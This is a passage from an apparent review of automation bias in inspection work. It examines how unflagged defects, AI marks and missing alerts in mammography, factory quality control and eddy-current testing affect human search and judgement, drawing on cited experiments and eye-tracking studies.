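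Figures from a trial may not apply in practice, even if the aid is unchanged. Organisers usually include far more defects than occur in practice because the trial would otherwise take too long. A third of the 180 mammograms showed cancer, whereas the share in a screened population is below 1%. With the workshop's sensitivity and specificity, if a third of the parts in a trial were cracked, 5% of the unflagged parts would be cracked, compared with 0.11% in production. Bayes' rule can correct for the difference in defect rates, but not for any change in how closely people look when defects are common.

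Small trials are also too imprecise to rule out that an aid does net harm. If the workshop tests its aid on 20 cracked parts and the aid flags 18, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The break-even point of 77% is well inside that range.

### Bias or sensible policy

Alberdi and colleagues use the term "normative reliance" for reliance consistent with rational decision-making. Users of an aid with many false prompts and few misses correctly learn that no prompt usually means no target, so they search unprompted areas less, especially if they cannot examine everything in detail. A limit on how many alarms users may raise can also justify reliance. A screening programme can recall only so many women for further tests, so if prompts lead to more recalls, readers have reason to require stronger evidence before recalling women without prompts.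 In their handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues warn that telling readers to disregard missing prompts entirely could be "normatively incorrect" because it would discard useful information.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people adjust their reliance sensibly. *Automated decision aids* reports that aids that were 75% reliable influenced people's choices less, and were trusted less, than aids that were 95% reliable. However, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns costs to the ways people divided their attention in a flight simulation. In this model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was, and participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it in a more costly way. This is evidence against treating every reduction in checking as efficient, though the best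 pattern depends on the costs that the model's designers assign to each task.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) explains that researchers often use such definitions because they have not agreed on a correct rate of acceptance. If a missing flag counts as advice, an inspector following the best possible policy would over-rely every time they passed an unflagged cracked part. This definition is useful for counting errors but not for judging the inspector, who cannot know which 10 of the 9,415 parts are cracked.

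*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a fairer standard by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into the loss from relying on the aid too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when the aid is more likely than the person to be right. An inspector might spend a sensible amount of time on unflagged parts but use it to study smooth surfaces, while skimming over the bolt holes where the aid usually fails. Telling this inspector to trust the aid less would not help much.

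A policy can also start out sensible and drift. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users learn the truth about an AI system only when they check its output, and otherwise form too favourable an impression of it. This is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about people, but it fits unflagged parts well. An inspector who searches them less will find fewer of the tool's misses, and will then see less reason to search. The handbook chapter adds that experience may not correct this well, because users most easily learn to recognise an aid's failures where they least need its help.

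Whether the reliance is worthwhile matters more than what it is called, and a workplace can investigate that. It needs the residual defect rate for each type of defect, which it can estimate by sampling unflagged items, and the rate at which its own inspectors catch defects the tool misses, with and without the aid. It must then weigh the extra misses against the time saved. If the workshop's inspector spends ten seconds less on each of the 9,415 unflagged parts, the workshop saves about 26 hours and misses three cracks, or nearly nine hours saved per missed crack. That may be worthwhile for decorative trim, but it would be indefensible for a turbine disc. No time is saved if the inspector spends as long as before on each part but notices less, like the participants in the life-support experiment who opened the right readings without taking them in.

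The workshop could also test whether inspectors adjust when the facts change. An inspector following a sensible policy should search unflagged parts harder after learning that a batch came from a faulty furnace, or that the supplier has altered the software. If inspectors know this and still search as they did before, they are acting out of habit, even if the habit was once justified.

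## How search is cut short where nothing is flagged

An inspector can miss an unflagged crack without ever judging it, either by not looking around the bolt hole or by looking there without taking in what they see. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both failures as effects of attention. Attention is limited, so when an aid seems to cover one part of a job, people attend more to the rest. They then collect less of the evidence that would expose the aid's mistakes, or pay little attention to what they collect. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens and the habit grows until the person notices a failure and becomes more careful again.

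The life-support experiment produced both failures, but its participants always had an alarm when something had broken. An inspector going through unflagged parts has no alarm, and nearly every part is sound. People search poorly under those conditions even without an aid.

### Searching for something rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and road scenes.

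Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation that involves two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people tend to require more evidence and end their search sooner.

Working radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 test mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancers made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the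 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were visible.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, and in the clinic only one radiologist read each test case. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the gap, because the radiologists did worse when they believed the patients were real. The test images also carried marks from detection software, so the effect persisted even with an aid.

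An aid may even strengthen the low-prevalence effect. After the workshop's aid sorts the parts, the inspector has a small flagged pile in which cracks are fairly common and a huge unflagged pile in which they are nine times rarer than before. If the effect applies to each pile separately, the inspector will search the unflagged parts less well, even with no opinion about the aid. This is an inference, since most experiments on the effect compare whole sessions with common or rare targets, rather than flagged and unflagged items within one session.

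Giving up early doesn't explain every miss. In *No stone unturned* (2026), participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a letter T on their sides, a task closer to turning a part over by hand than to viewing a photograph. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, but there was no sign that they then spent less time on trials without one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that would fit this result. Someone whose mind has wandered may carry out a full search and still miss the target.

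Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying immature blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback on their answers. Inspectors seldom hear about the cracks they miss, so the effect on unflagged parts might be weaker than in the laboratory. But radiologists get no immediate feedback either, and they missed far more cancers in the clinic.

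### Mammogram readers when the software misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British National Health Service's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial program that marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the program failed. It missed the cancer in 14 and wrongly flagged 14 that were free of cancer. It was right about the other 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

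Of the 14 cancers that the program missed, a typical reader found 10 without AI but only 5 or 6 with it, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. The same people read the same images both times, so the difficulty of seeing these cancers cannot explain the fall.

The readers' eyes also paused less often on these cases, with 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The difference is real but very small, about 13 fixations instead of 14 over half a minute. One lost fixation can hardly explain four or five missed cancers, unless it was the one that would have revealed the cancer. The rate also doesn't show where the readers looked. Some may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed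 it, which would be a failure of judgement rather than of search.

On the 14 cancer-free cases that the program wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Fixations on these cases shortened slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but did not change when the program's output was correct. Taib and colleagues take the shorter fixations as a sign that readers reviewed the false flags more superficially. However, readers recalled fewer of these women with AI, and they should have recalled more if they were simply complying with the flags.

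Low scores on the program's marks may well have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the program made three marks, two with a score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with AI.

Both results could also have arisen if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, since they would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. All of them read without AI first, so the design does not rule out such a change unrelated to the program. The study was also a pilot of a single vendor's product, with only six cancer-free cases that the program correctly left unmarked, and Hall reports that the readers had little experience of working with AI. The researchers selected the cases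 so that the program would miss 14 of the 40 cancers, and the results therefore cannot show whether the program would help or harm a screening service overall.

Other eye-tracking research suggests a narrower search can be useful when the marks are in the right places. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without a different program. The radiologists told cancers from normal cases better with AI, on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity across all thresholds. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, they spent more time with AI on regions containing real lesions, and there was no evidence that their average sensitivity, specificity or reading time changed.

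Radiologists using AI had less attention left for the rest of the breast. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* gives an example from a woman without cancer, in which one radiologist's fixations covered 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* adds that readers looked over more of the breast before they switched the marks on. Looking at less of the image saves effort and does little harm when the program has found the cancer, but Taib's 14 missed cancers suggest that readers may miss the cancer when the program has not found it.

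Faster reading can similarly reduce detection. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), AI support cut the average time for a pair of readers to assess a case from 21 seconds to 13. Sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28%. Here too, readers with AI called fewer cases suspicious, so a stricter threshold, as well as a shorter search, may explain the missed cancers.

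### A written message instead of marks

A bright mark on an image attracts the eye involuntarily, so people might miss unmarked cancers simply because the marks draw their attention elsewhere. If that is the reason, the remedy would be to remove the marks.

Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this by replacing the marks with a written message beside the mammogram. They ran four experiments with 152 participants in all, none of them medical experts. After training, each participant judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. The message appeared correctly beside 20 of the 30 images with cancer and falsely beside 90 of the 270 without. Participants knew that the aid would sometimes be wrong but not how often.

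The experiments differed in how certain the message sounded and in what happened when the aid found nothing:

| | Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | "Cancer Present" | none |
| Experiment 2 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| Experiment 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| Experiment 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Participants still over-relied on the aid. In the four experiments combined, they missed more of the cancers that the aid had not announced than of those it had, and they raised more false alarms on images that it had wrongly called suspicious. The aid did not mark the images, so misplaced attention to a mark cannot explain these errors. In Experiment 2, however, participants missed more of the announced cancers than of the others, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

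An explicit all-clear did more harm than no message. When every image had a message, participants missed more cancers overall, and the gap between announced and unannounced cancers was wider. They missed the fewest in Experiment 1, where the aid made a definite statement or none at all. False alarms did not differ between the experiments. In each, participants called about 16% or 17% of the images cancerous, when 10% were.

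The message mainly changed how willing people were to answer "cancer", not how well they could tell cancers from healthy tissue. They may have seen something suspicious but been less ready to call it cancer because the aid had found nothing. They may also have stopped looking sooner, which would reduce both the real cancers and the false alarms they reported. Counts of right and wrong answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

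Some of the shift was also sensible, since 18% of the images the aid called suspicious had a cancer, compared with 5% of the rest. The experiments show that moving the flag off the picture is not enough to eliminate over-reliance. But they had no group without an aid, so they do not show how many of the unannounced cancers participants would have missed anyway.

### Boxes on chocolate moulds

Factory products are more uniform than breasts, and a defect in them can be much easier to recognise once found, in which case most of the work is searching. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated this kind of work in a chocolate factory in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*. Participants had five seconds to decide whether a photograph of a mould with 81 chocolate bars showed a faulty one. Before each photograph, a message told them whether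 an AI system had classed the chocolate as faulty or okay. In half of the experiment, a red box also showed where the system had supposedly found the fault.

The system was fake, so the researchers could control its mistakes. Sometimes it called a faulty mould okay. Other times it correctly called the mould faulty but put the box on a bar with no fault, leaving the real fault unmarked. The workshop equivalent would be a part with a box around a smear of dye and none around the crack.

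The researchers ran two experiments with 30 participants each. The table gives the results of the harder one, in which every fault was a small fracture.

| The system's output on a faulty mould | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes | Fault looked at, without boxes | Fault looked at, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", with any box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| "Faulty", with any box on a sound bar | 29.3% | 54.1% | 74.9% | 53.6% |
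| "Okay", with no box | 43.1% | 50.9% | 68.9% | 68.4% |

Across all the moulds, including the sound ones, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2.

A misplaced box, however, raised errors from 29.3% to 54.1%. Participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes, and looked at the real fault much less often. They apparently checked the box, saw a sound bar and decided that the system had made a mistake, although accepting its message without checking would have been correct.

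When the system called a faulty mould okay, the boxes made no significant difference. Participants looked at the fault just as often in the half of the experiment with boxes as in the half without. This is evidence against the idea that the absence of an expected box makes people search less. But both halves included the message, and that seems to have mattered. Without any boxes, participants missed 43.1% of faults after reading that the chocolate was okay and 29.3% after reading that it was faulty. The harder experiment had no unaided condition, so nobody can say how much of that gap came from false reassurance and how much from useful warnings.

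Müller and colleagues saw little over-reliance in these results. They suggest that participants may have been saving effort rather than acting irrationally, since checking one box is much easier than searching 80 other bars. The conditions also encouraged people to keep looking, because two-thirds of the moulds were faulty and the system's messages and boxes were right only 70% of the time. An inspector with a good aid and a well-run process, by contrast, might search hundreds of unflagged parts without finding anything. The participants were mostly young people from a university's volunteer pool, so the experiment is also weak evidence about trained inspectors.

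### What eye movements can show

If an inspector's eyes never came near a crack, the inspector probably missed it rather than saw it and dismissed it. Eye tracking can therefore identify many failures of search, which a record of right and wrong answers cannot. In the chocolate experiment, it showed that a misplaced box kept people from looking at the fault. Decision times would not have revealed this, because people spent the time they saved on the rest of the mould studying the box.

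Looking at a defect is weak evidence that a person noticed it. When boxes were available and the system wrongly called a mould okay, participants looked at the fault in 68.4% of cases but reported it in 49.1%. So in at least 19% of these moulds, they looked at the fault and still passed the chocolate, which accounts for more than a third of their errors. Some of those looks may have been accidental, because the researchers counted any fixation within a square about five times as wide as the fault as a look.

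A brief fixation on a defect is consistent with the person looking at it without registering it, while a long one suggests that the person considered something and dismissed it. But a person can stare at one spot while thinking about something else, so no fixation length proves that someone noticed a defect.

Eye movements alone cannot show why an inspector stopped searching. The inspector may stop because cracks are rare, because the shift is nearly over or because the aid has flagged nothing, and the eyes may follow the same path in all three cases. To attribute the stop to the aid, researchers still need to compare aided with unaided work, preferably with half of the participants using the aid first and the other half working unaided first.

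Few eye-tracking studies have looked at what happens when an aid misses something. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), for example, reports a pilot study of chest X-rays with simulated marks, but the study had only three readers, and its main analysis covered only abnormalities that the marks had correctly identified. To study misses in the inspection of cracked parts, researchers would need to have the software leave some real cracks unmarked and record whether inspectors looked at them.

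## How a missing flag changes the judgement of a visible sign

An inspector may search a part thoroughly, find a faint line beside a bolt hole, and still pass the part. The line could be a crack or leftover dye. The inspector is unsure, notices that the software has drawn no box around it, and so decides it is dye. Better searching would not prevent this mistake, because the inspector found the crack but misjudged it.

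The weight an inspector should give the missing box depends on how well the aid handles lines like this one. Suppose the inspector puts the chance of a crack at 30% before considering the aid. If the aid boxes 90% of cracks and 5% of harmless lines, the missing box lowers that chance to about 4%, and passing the part may be reasonable. If it boxes only half of short, faint cracks and 20% of harmless lines that resemble them, the chance falls only to about 21%. Signs that are hard for people to judge tend to be hard for software too, so an inspector who relies on the aid's overall record will be too reassured by a missing box on doubtful parts.

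### Mammogram readers with and without marks

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) came across this problem partly by accident in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They wanted to know how often readers go wrong when detection software has missed a cancer. The British trial with 50 readers and 180 mammograms had included too few such cancers to tell, so they assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked. The researchers kept the number of correctly marked cancers close to what readers had seen in the trial so that the software's poor performance would not be obvious.

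Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial judged the new cases with the marks. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer for further tests, compared with 76% in the trial. The new cancers might have been harder to see, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without the software. This group recalled 68% of the women with cancer. The table shows the share of correct decisions in each group.

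| | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy women, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy women, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior readers from the unaided group looked at them again, knowing where each cancer was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the 30 cancers were probably undetectable on a mammogram, including four of the nine unmarked ones. When those six cancers were excluded, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%.

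The readers with the software seem not to have noticed how badly it was doing, though only 10 of the 20 returned the questionnaire about this. Eight of the 10 thought the share of cancers was no larger among the new cases than in the trial, and eight thought the new cases were at least as easy to read. Four believed the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, but it had missed two-thirds of them, up from about a third. Five found the marks more useful than in the trial because they had noticed fewer distracting ones.

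The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. The group with the software also did somewhat worse on the correctly marked cancers. Missing marks cannot explain that difference, which could be chance or may mean that these readers were stricter to begin with. Even so, the gap between the groups was larger on unmarked cancers (21 points, excluding those that were probably undetectable) than on correctly marked ones (nine points).

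The size of the gap is a poor guide to what happened in real screening. The readers knew the software as a sensitive tool, and nobody warned them that it would miss 20 of 30 cancers. The manufacturer had also already replaced that version of the software at least twice.

### Evidence that missing marks reassured readers

In the original trial, readers judged every case once with the software's marks and once without, and they made a different recall decision about 28% of the time. When a reader had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software, the decision made with it tended to be closer to "no recall". Decisions about women with cancer showed no such pattern. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance that they could let a doubtful case go, which they believe the designers had not anticipated. They admit that the changes could be random,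 since experts often change their minds about the same case. An unsure verdict on a healthy woman is also likely to be closer to "no recall" on any other reading, because most readings of healthy women end that way.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the trial's paper forms to study individual signs instead of whole mammograms. On these forms, readers had drawn each feature that caught their attention and rated its suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The researchers took the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, in which an expert had identified 82 cancerous features. With the software, readers drew the features that it had not correctly marked 4.7 percentage points less often than without it, and rated them 3 or higher 3.7 points less often.

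These figures only partly separate search from judgement. Readers drew fewer of the unmarked features, which accounts for the whole fall in high ratings. If they had drawn these features as often as before but played them down, only the ratings would have fallen. But a reader who sees a faint shadow and dismisses it has little reason to draw it, so a dismissed feature looks the same on the form as one the reader never saw.

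False marks offer clearer evidence of an effect on judgement. When the software marked a harmless feature, readers drew it 12.3 percentage points more often and rated it as suspicious 4.9 percentage points more often. This suggests that they often examined a marked feature and rejected it, but sometimes judged it suspicious because of the mark. The researchers concluded that readers were using marks to help decide how malignant a feature was, against the manufacturer's recommendation. The lack of a mark could plausibly have the opposite effect and make a cancer seem less suspicious.

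The 2004 study set aside some cancers as probably undetectable, four of which the software did not mark. Calculated from the study's percentages, readers without the software recalled the women with these four cancers in more than a third of readings, compared with about 6% for readers with it. If nobody could see these cancers, the unaided readers must have been reacting to something else on the films. That is quite possible, because about 13.5% of the recalls for the less obvious cancers in the original trial were based on some other feature. The software may therefore have made readers less willing to recall a woman on any doubtful sign, whether or not it was the cancer.

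### Three paths to the same miss

In their 2009 paper, Alberdi and colleagues describe three ways an aid could lead someone to miss a target. One is reduced search, in which the reader does not look at everything. Another is explicit diagnostic misuse, in which the reader gives the marks more weight than the designers intended. Under the procedure for the mammogram software, readers who had decided to recall a woman were not allowed to change that decision after seeing the marks. A reader who did so would be breaking a known rule, and could recognise this afterwards.

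The remaining path is a raised threshold, in which the reader starts to require stronger signs to recall a woman when no mark supports the recall. A reader who would have recalled a woman for a moderately suspicious shadow when working alone now holds back to see what the software marks. This breaks no rule, and the reader may not know it is happening.

A raised threshold could also persist under a procedure designed to prevent over-reliance. Suppose the workshop makes its inspector record a provisional verdict on each part before the boxes appear. The inspector then has to search every part, and any later change to the verdict is recorded. But an inspector who knows the boxes are coming can leave doubtful lines out of the provisional verdict and count on the software to pick out the real cracks.

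Alberdi and colleagues also argue that an aid can increase misses among people who distrust it. Its presence may make them feel less responsible, much as people tend to do less when they share a task. They may also rely on it when a sign is very uncertain and they have nothing better to consult. An aid can do harm even when nobody follows it, because its false marks take time to dismiss, which leaves less time for the rest of the image. People may also dismiss a correct mark that appears among several obviously wrong ones.

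The researchers offer these paths as plausible conjectures, based on their own screening data and earlier psychology research, and do not estimate how common each one is. The claim about distrust fits the flight simulator experiment, in which students underrated the aid and relied on it anyway. It also means telling inspectors to be more sceptical of the software might achieve little.

### Which readers gain and which lose

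The effect of an aid may depend on how well the person performs without it. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software slightly helped the 44 weaker readers in the trial on easy cancers and hurt the six strongest on difficult ones. They measured readers' ability as the share of women with cancer they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled. A perfect reader would score 1, and one who recalled women at random would score 0. Without the software, the readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76, and the six strongest at least 0.65.

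Without the software, the two groups were almost equally good on easy cancers, but on the 15 difficult ones the six strongest readers recalled 40% and the others 29%. A loss of 14.5 percentage points would leave the strongest readers at about 26%, slightly below the others' unaided rate. The software correctly marked only four of these 15 cancers, so the missing marks may have led the strongest readers to dismiss cancers they would have recalled unaided.

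The evidence does not quite support that conclusion. The researchers picked the six readers by their unaided results, so some had probably been lucky and would have done worse on another reading with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' ability was not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, though the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08). The 2008 analysis reduced the problem by scoring each reader on both sets of readings, and it still found a loss among roughly the best 10% to 20%. However, that loss was on cancerous features that the software had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract these readers, or that readers used to seeing false marks may become less suspicious of a borderline feature when the software marks it.

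### Doubtful signs and newer software

Modern AI programs are more accurate than the software in the British trial, but readers still seem to dismiss doubtful signs when a program does not flag them. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Two readers rated how suspicious each case looked on a five-point scale, so the researchers could follow what happened to the cases that had looked doubtful without AI.

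With AI, the readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. In 161 of the 168 changes to clear, they had rated the case 3, the middle of the scale. They reversed 30% of their verdicts on such cases in one set of readings and 48% in the other. They hardly ever changed a verdict to clear when they had rated the case 4 or 5.

Most of these reversals were correct. Of the 161 doubtful cases that readers cleared with AI, 107 involved healthy women and 54 women with cancer. After the readers discussed the flagged cases and agreed on whom to recall, as they would in real screening, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

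Readers were more willing to abandon vague signs, such as distorted tissue or a difference between the two breasts, than sharper ones such as specks of calcium. Yet they were right at least three-quarters of the time when they cleared a case with a vague sign, and wrong in 12 of 17 verdicts when they cleared one with calcium specks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that false reassurance may not be limited to vague signs.

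As in Taib's eye-tracking study, all the radiologists read without AI first, so they may have become stricter later for reasons unrelated to the AI. This is more plausible because they had wrongly recalled a third of the healthy women in the first round. Random changes of mind are an unlikely explanation, though, since they would not produce 168 changes in one direction and six in the other.

### A wrong rating compared with a missing mark

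When a program leaves out a mark, readers must draw their own conclusion, but some programs supply one. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the supplied conclusion is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

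| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, resisted the wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially easy to mislead when the suggested category was more serious than the correct one.

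These drops of 37 to 60 points are not comparable with the 21-point gap on unmarked cancers in the 2004 study. Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones rather than aided with unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have rated correctly alone. Choosing the exact category is also harder than deciding whether to recall a woman, and a reader can be one category out without changing what happens to her. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the failure rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

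Sánchez nevertheless thinks that a missing alert may be as harmful as an incorrect one, citing the eye-tracking study in which readers found far fewer of the cancers that a program had missed. In any single case, an explicit wrong assurance is probably more persuasive than a missing alert. Patterson and Kunar's participants, for example, missed more cancers when the aid displayed an all-clear than when it displayed nothing. But an explicit rating gives the reader something to disagree with, and a supervisor can later compare it with the reader's own. When a reader dismisses a shadow because the program didn't mark it, the record shows only that the reader and the program agreed.

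Readers sometimes reject a program's advice even when it is correct. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in January 2026, second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, including 13 that AI had correctly marked but the readers rejected. Bad advice from AI is also not necessarily more harmful than bad advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert.

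### What responsibility the inspector bears

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows a flag, or the absence of one, without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person considers that evidence and follows the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence and the strong form with deference, by which they mean treating the system's verdict as more credible than one's own simply because the system produced it.

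An inspector who never looks around the bolt hole shows the weak form. Whether the inspector is to blame depends on whether looking was a realistic option. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone trained for the job could recognise, without unreasonable effort, that it contradicts the aid. They also suggest that an error caused by an unreasonable workload is not automation bias. A manager who allows four seconds for each part is more responsible than the inspector for the unexamined bolt holes.

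In the strong form, an inspector sees the line, judges it to be a crack, and still passes the part because the software has not marked it with a box. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this especially troubling in high-stakes work, because a person is kept in the process to weigh the particular case. "I thought it was a crack, but the software is usually right" is a reason to trust the software in general, but it does not address the evidence that this part is cracked.

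Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, alone and with AI. In 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), the experts gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one from the AI. In another 29, they improved their answer by changing it to match the AI. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

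The inspector who is unsure about the line fits neither form well, having looked at the evidence without knowing that it contradicts the aid. Someone with little confidence in their own judgement might be rational to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's abilities justify, however unsure the user is. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular earnings is creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer accepts the rating despite knowing that the system's data included few people with such earnings.

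The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to discount the rating. Their argument is weaker where they use the correctness of a decision to judge whether trust was excessive, as they do with the pathologists, since even a sensible policy produces some errors. The 38 harmful changes show that deferring did not help overall in that experiment, but not that each change was unreasonable when the expert made it.

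It would be fairer to judge the inspector by what they knew, or should have known, about the aid. An inspector who has learned that the software often misses short cracks beside bolt holes, and still relies on the missing box to decide, is in the same position as the loan officer. If the supplier quoted only an overall sensitivity of 90%, the supplier and the employer did more to cause the mistake. It is harder to blame the inspector for a raised threshold, because they may be unaware of it. The employer can more easily discover it by comparing the same inspector's verdicts on doubtful parts with and without the aid.

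The law offers little guidance so far, at least in medicine. Sánchez says that a clinician might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Sánchez also notes that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence cases for England's health service, has begun to receive claims that name AI as a possible factor. Daniel Sokol, the ethicist who reported this, recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's recommendation, giving reasons other than that the system made it. This would be hard to do for a missing flag, because an inspector would have to record every doubtful line they decided to ignore.

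## Checking a machine's findings in materials, aircraft and baggage inspection

Some inspection software writes the report itself, listing each defect with its position and size, and the inspector checks and signs it. In the workshop, the list for the tray of six parts would have two entries, one for the real crack and one for the smear of dye, and would omit the faint crack beside the bolt hole.

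Such a list needs two checks. The inspector can check whether the entries are right by going to each listed position, looking at what is there and measuring it. Checking whether the list is complete requires searching all six parts without consulting the list, then comparing the results with it. This repeats the original inspection, and avoiding that work is a large part of the reason for buying the software. The inspector's signature covers both checks, even though working through the list prompts only the first.

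### Eddy-current testing and the written defect list

Eddy-current testing finds flaws at or near the surface of a metal. Enkvist, Edland and Svenson (1999) explain in *Human Factors Aspects of Non-Destructive Testing in the Nuclear Power Context* that a probe exposes the material to a changing magnetic field, which creates a second electromagnetic field. The instrument detects the disturbance a crack causes in this second field. An inspector testing manually moves the probe while watching the signals on a screen, and has to remember which areas are done. In mechanised testing, a machine moves the probe and records the data, so an inspector can study them later, more than once, and ask a colleague for a second opinion.

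Software can also analyze the recorded data before anyone looks at it. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes a program developed to list flaws in the welds of the canisters in which Sweden and Finland plan to bury spent nuclear fuel. The inspector checks the list before reporting the findings. In published tests, a detection algorithm found 99% of simple artificial defects in eddy-current data, but detection rates can be lower for real defects, which have more complicated shapes.

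Between 2009 and 2011, experts at the Swedish and Finnish waste companies analysed how mechanised testing could fail. Bertović's *Assessing and Treating Risks in Mechanised NDT* (2018) reports that they identified 90 possible failures in evaluating the data, and that over-trust in automation was among the causes. Some of these failures, such as opening the wrong data file, happen before anyone looks for defects. The resulting list of defects can then look normal even though it describes the wrong weld. Evaluation errors are also harder to catch than scanning errors, which the person evaluating the data may still notice.

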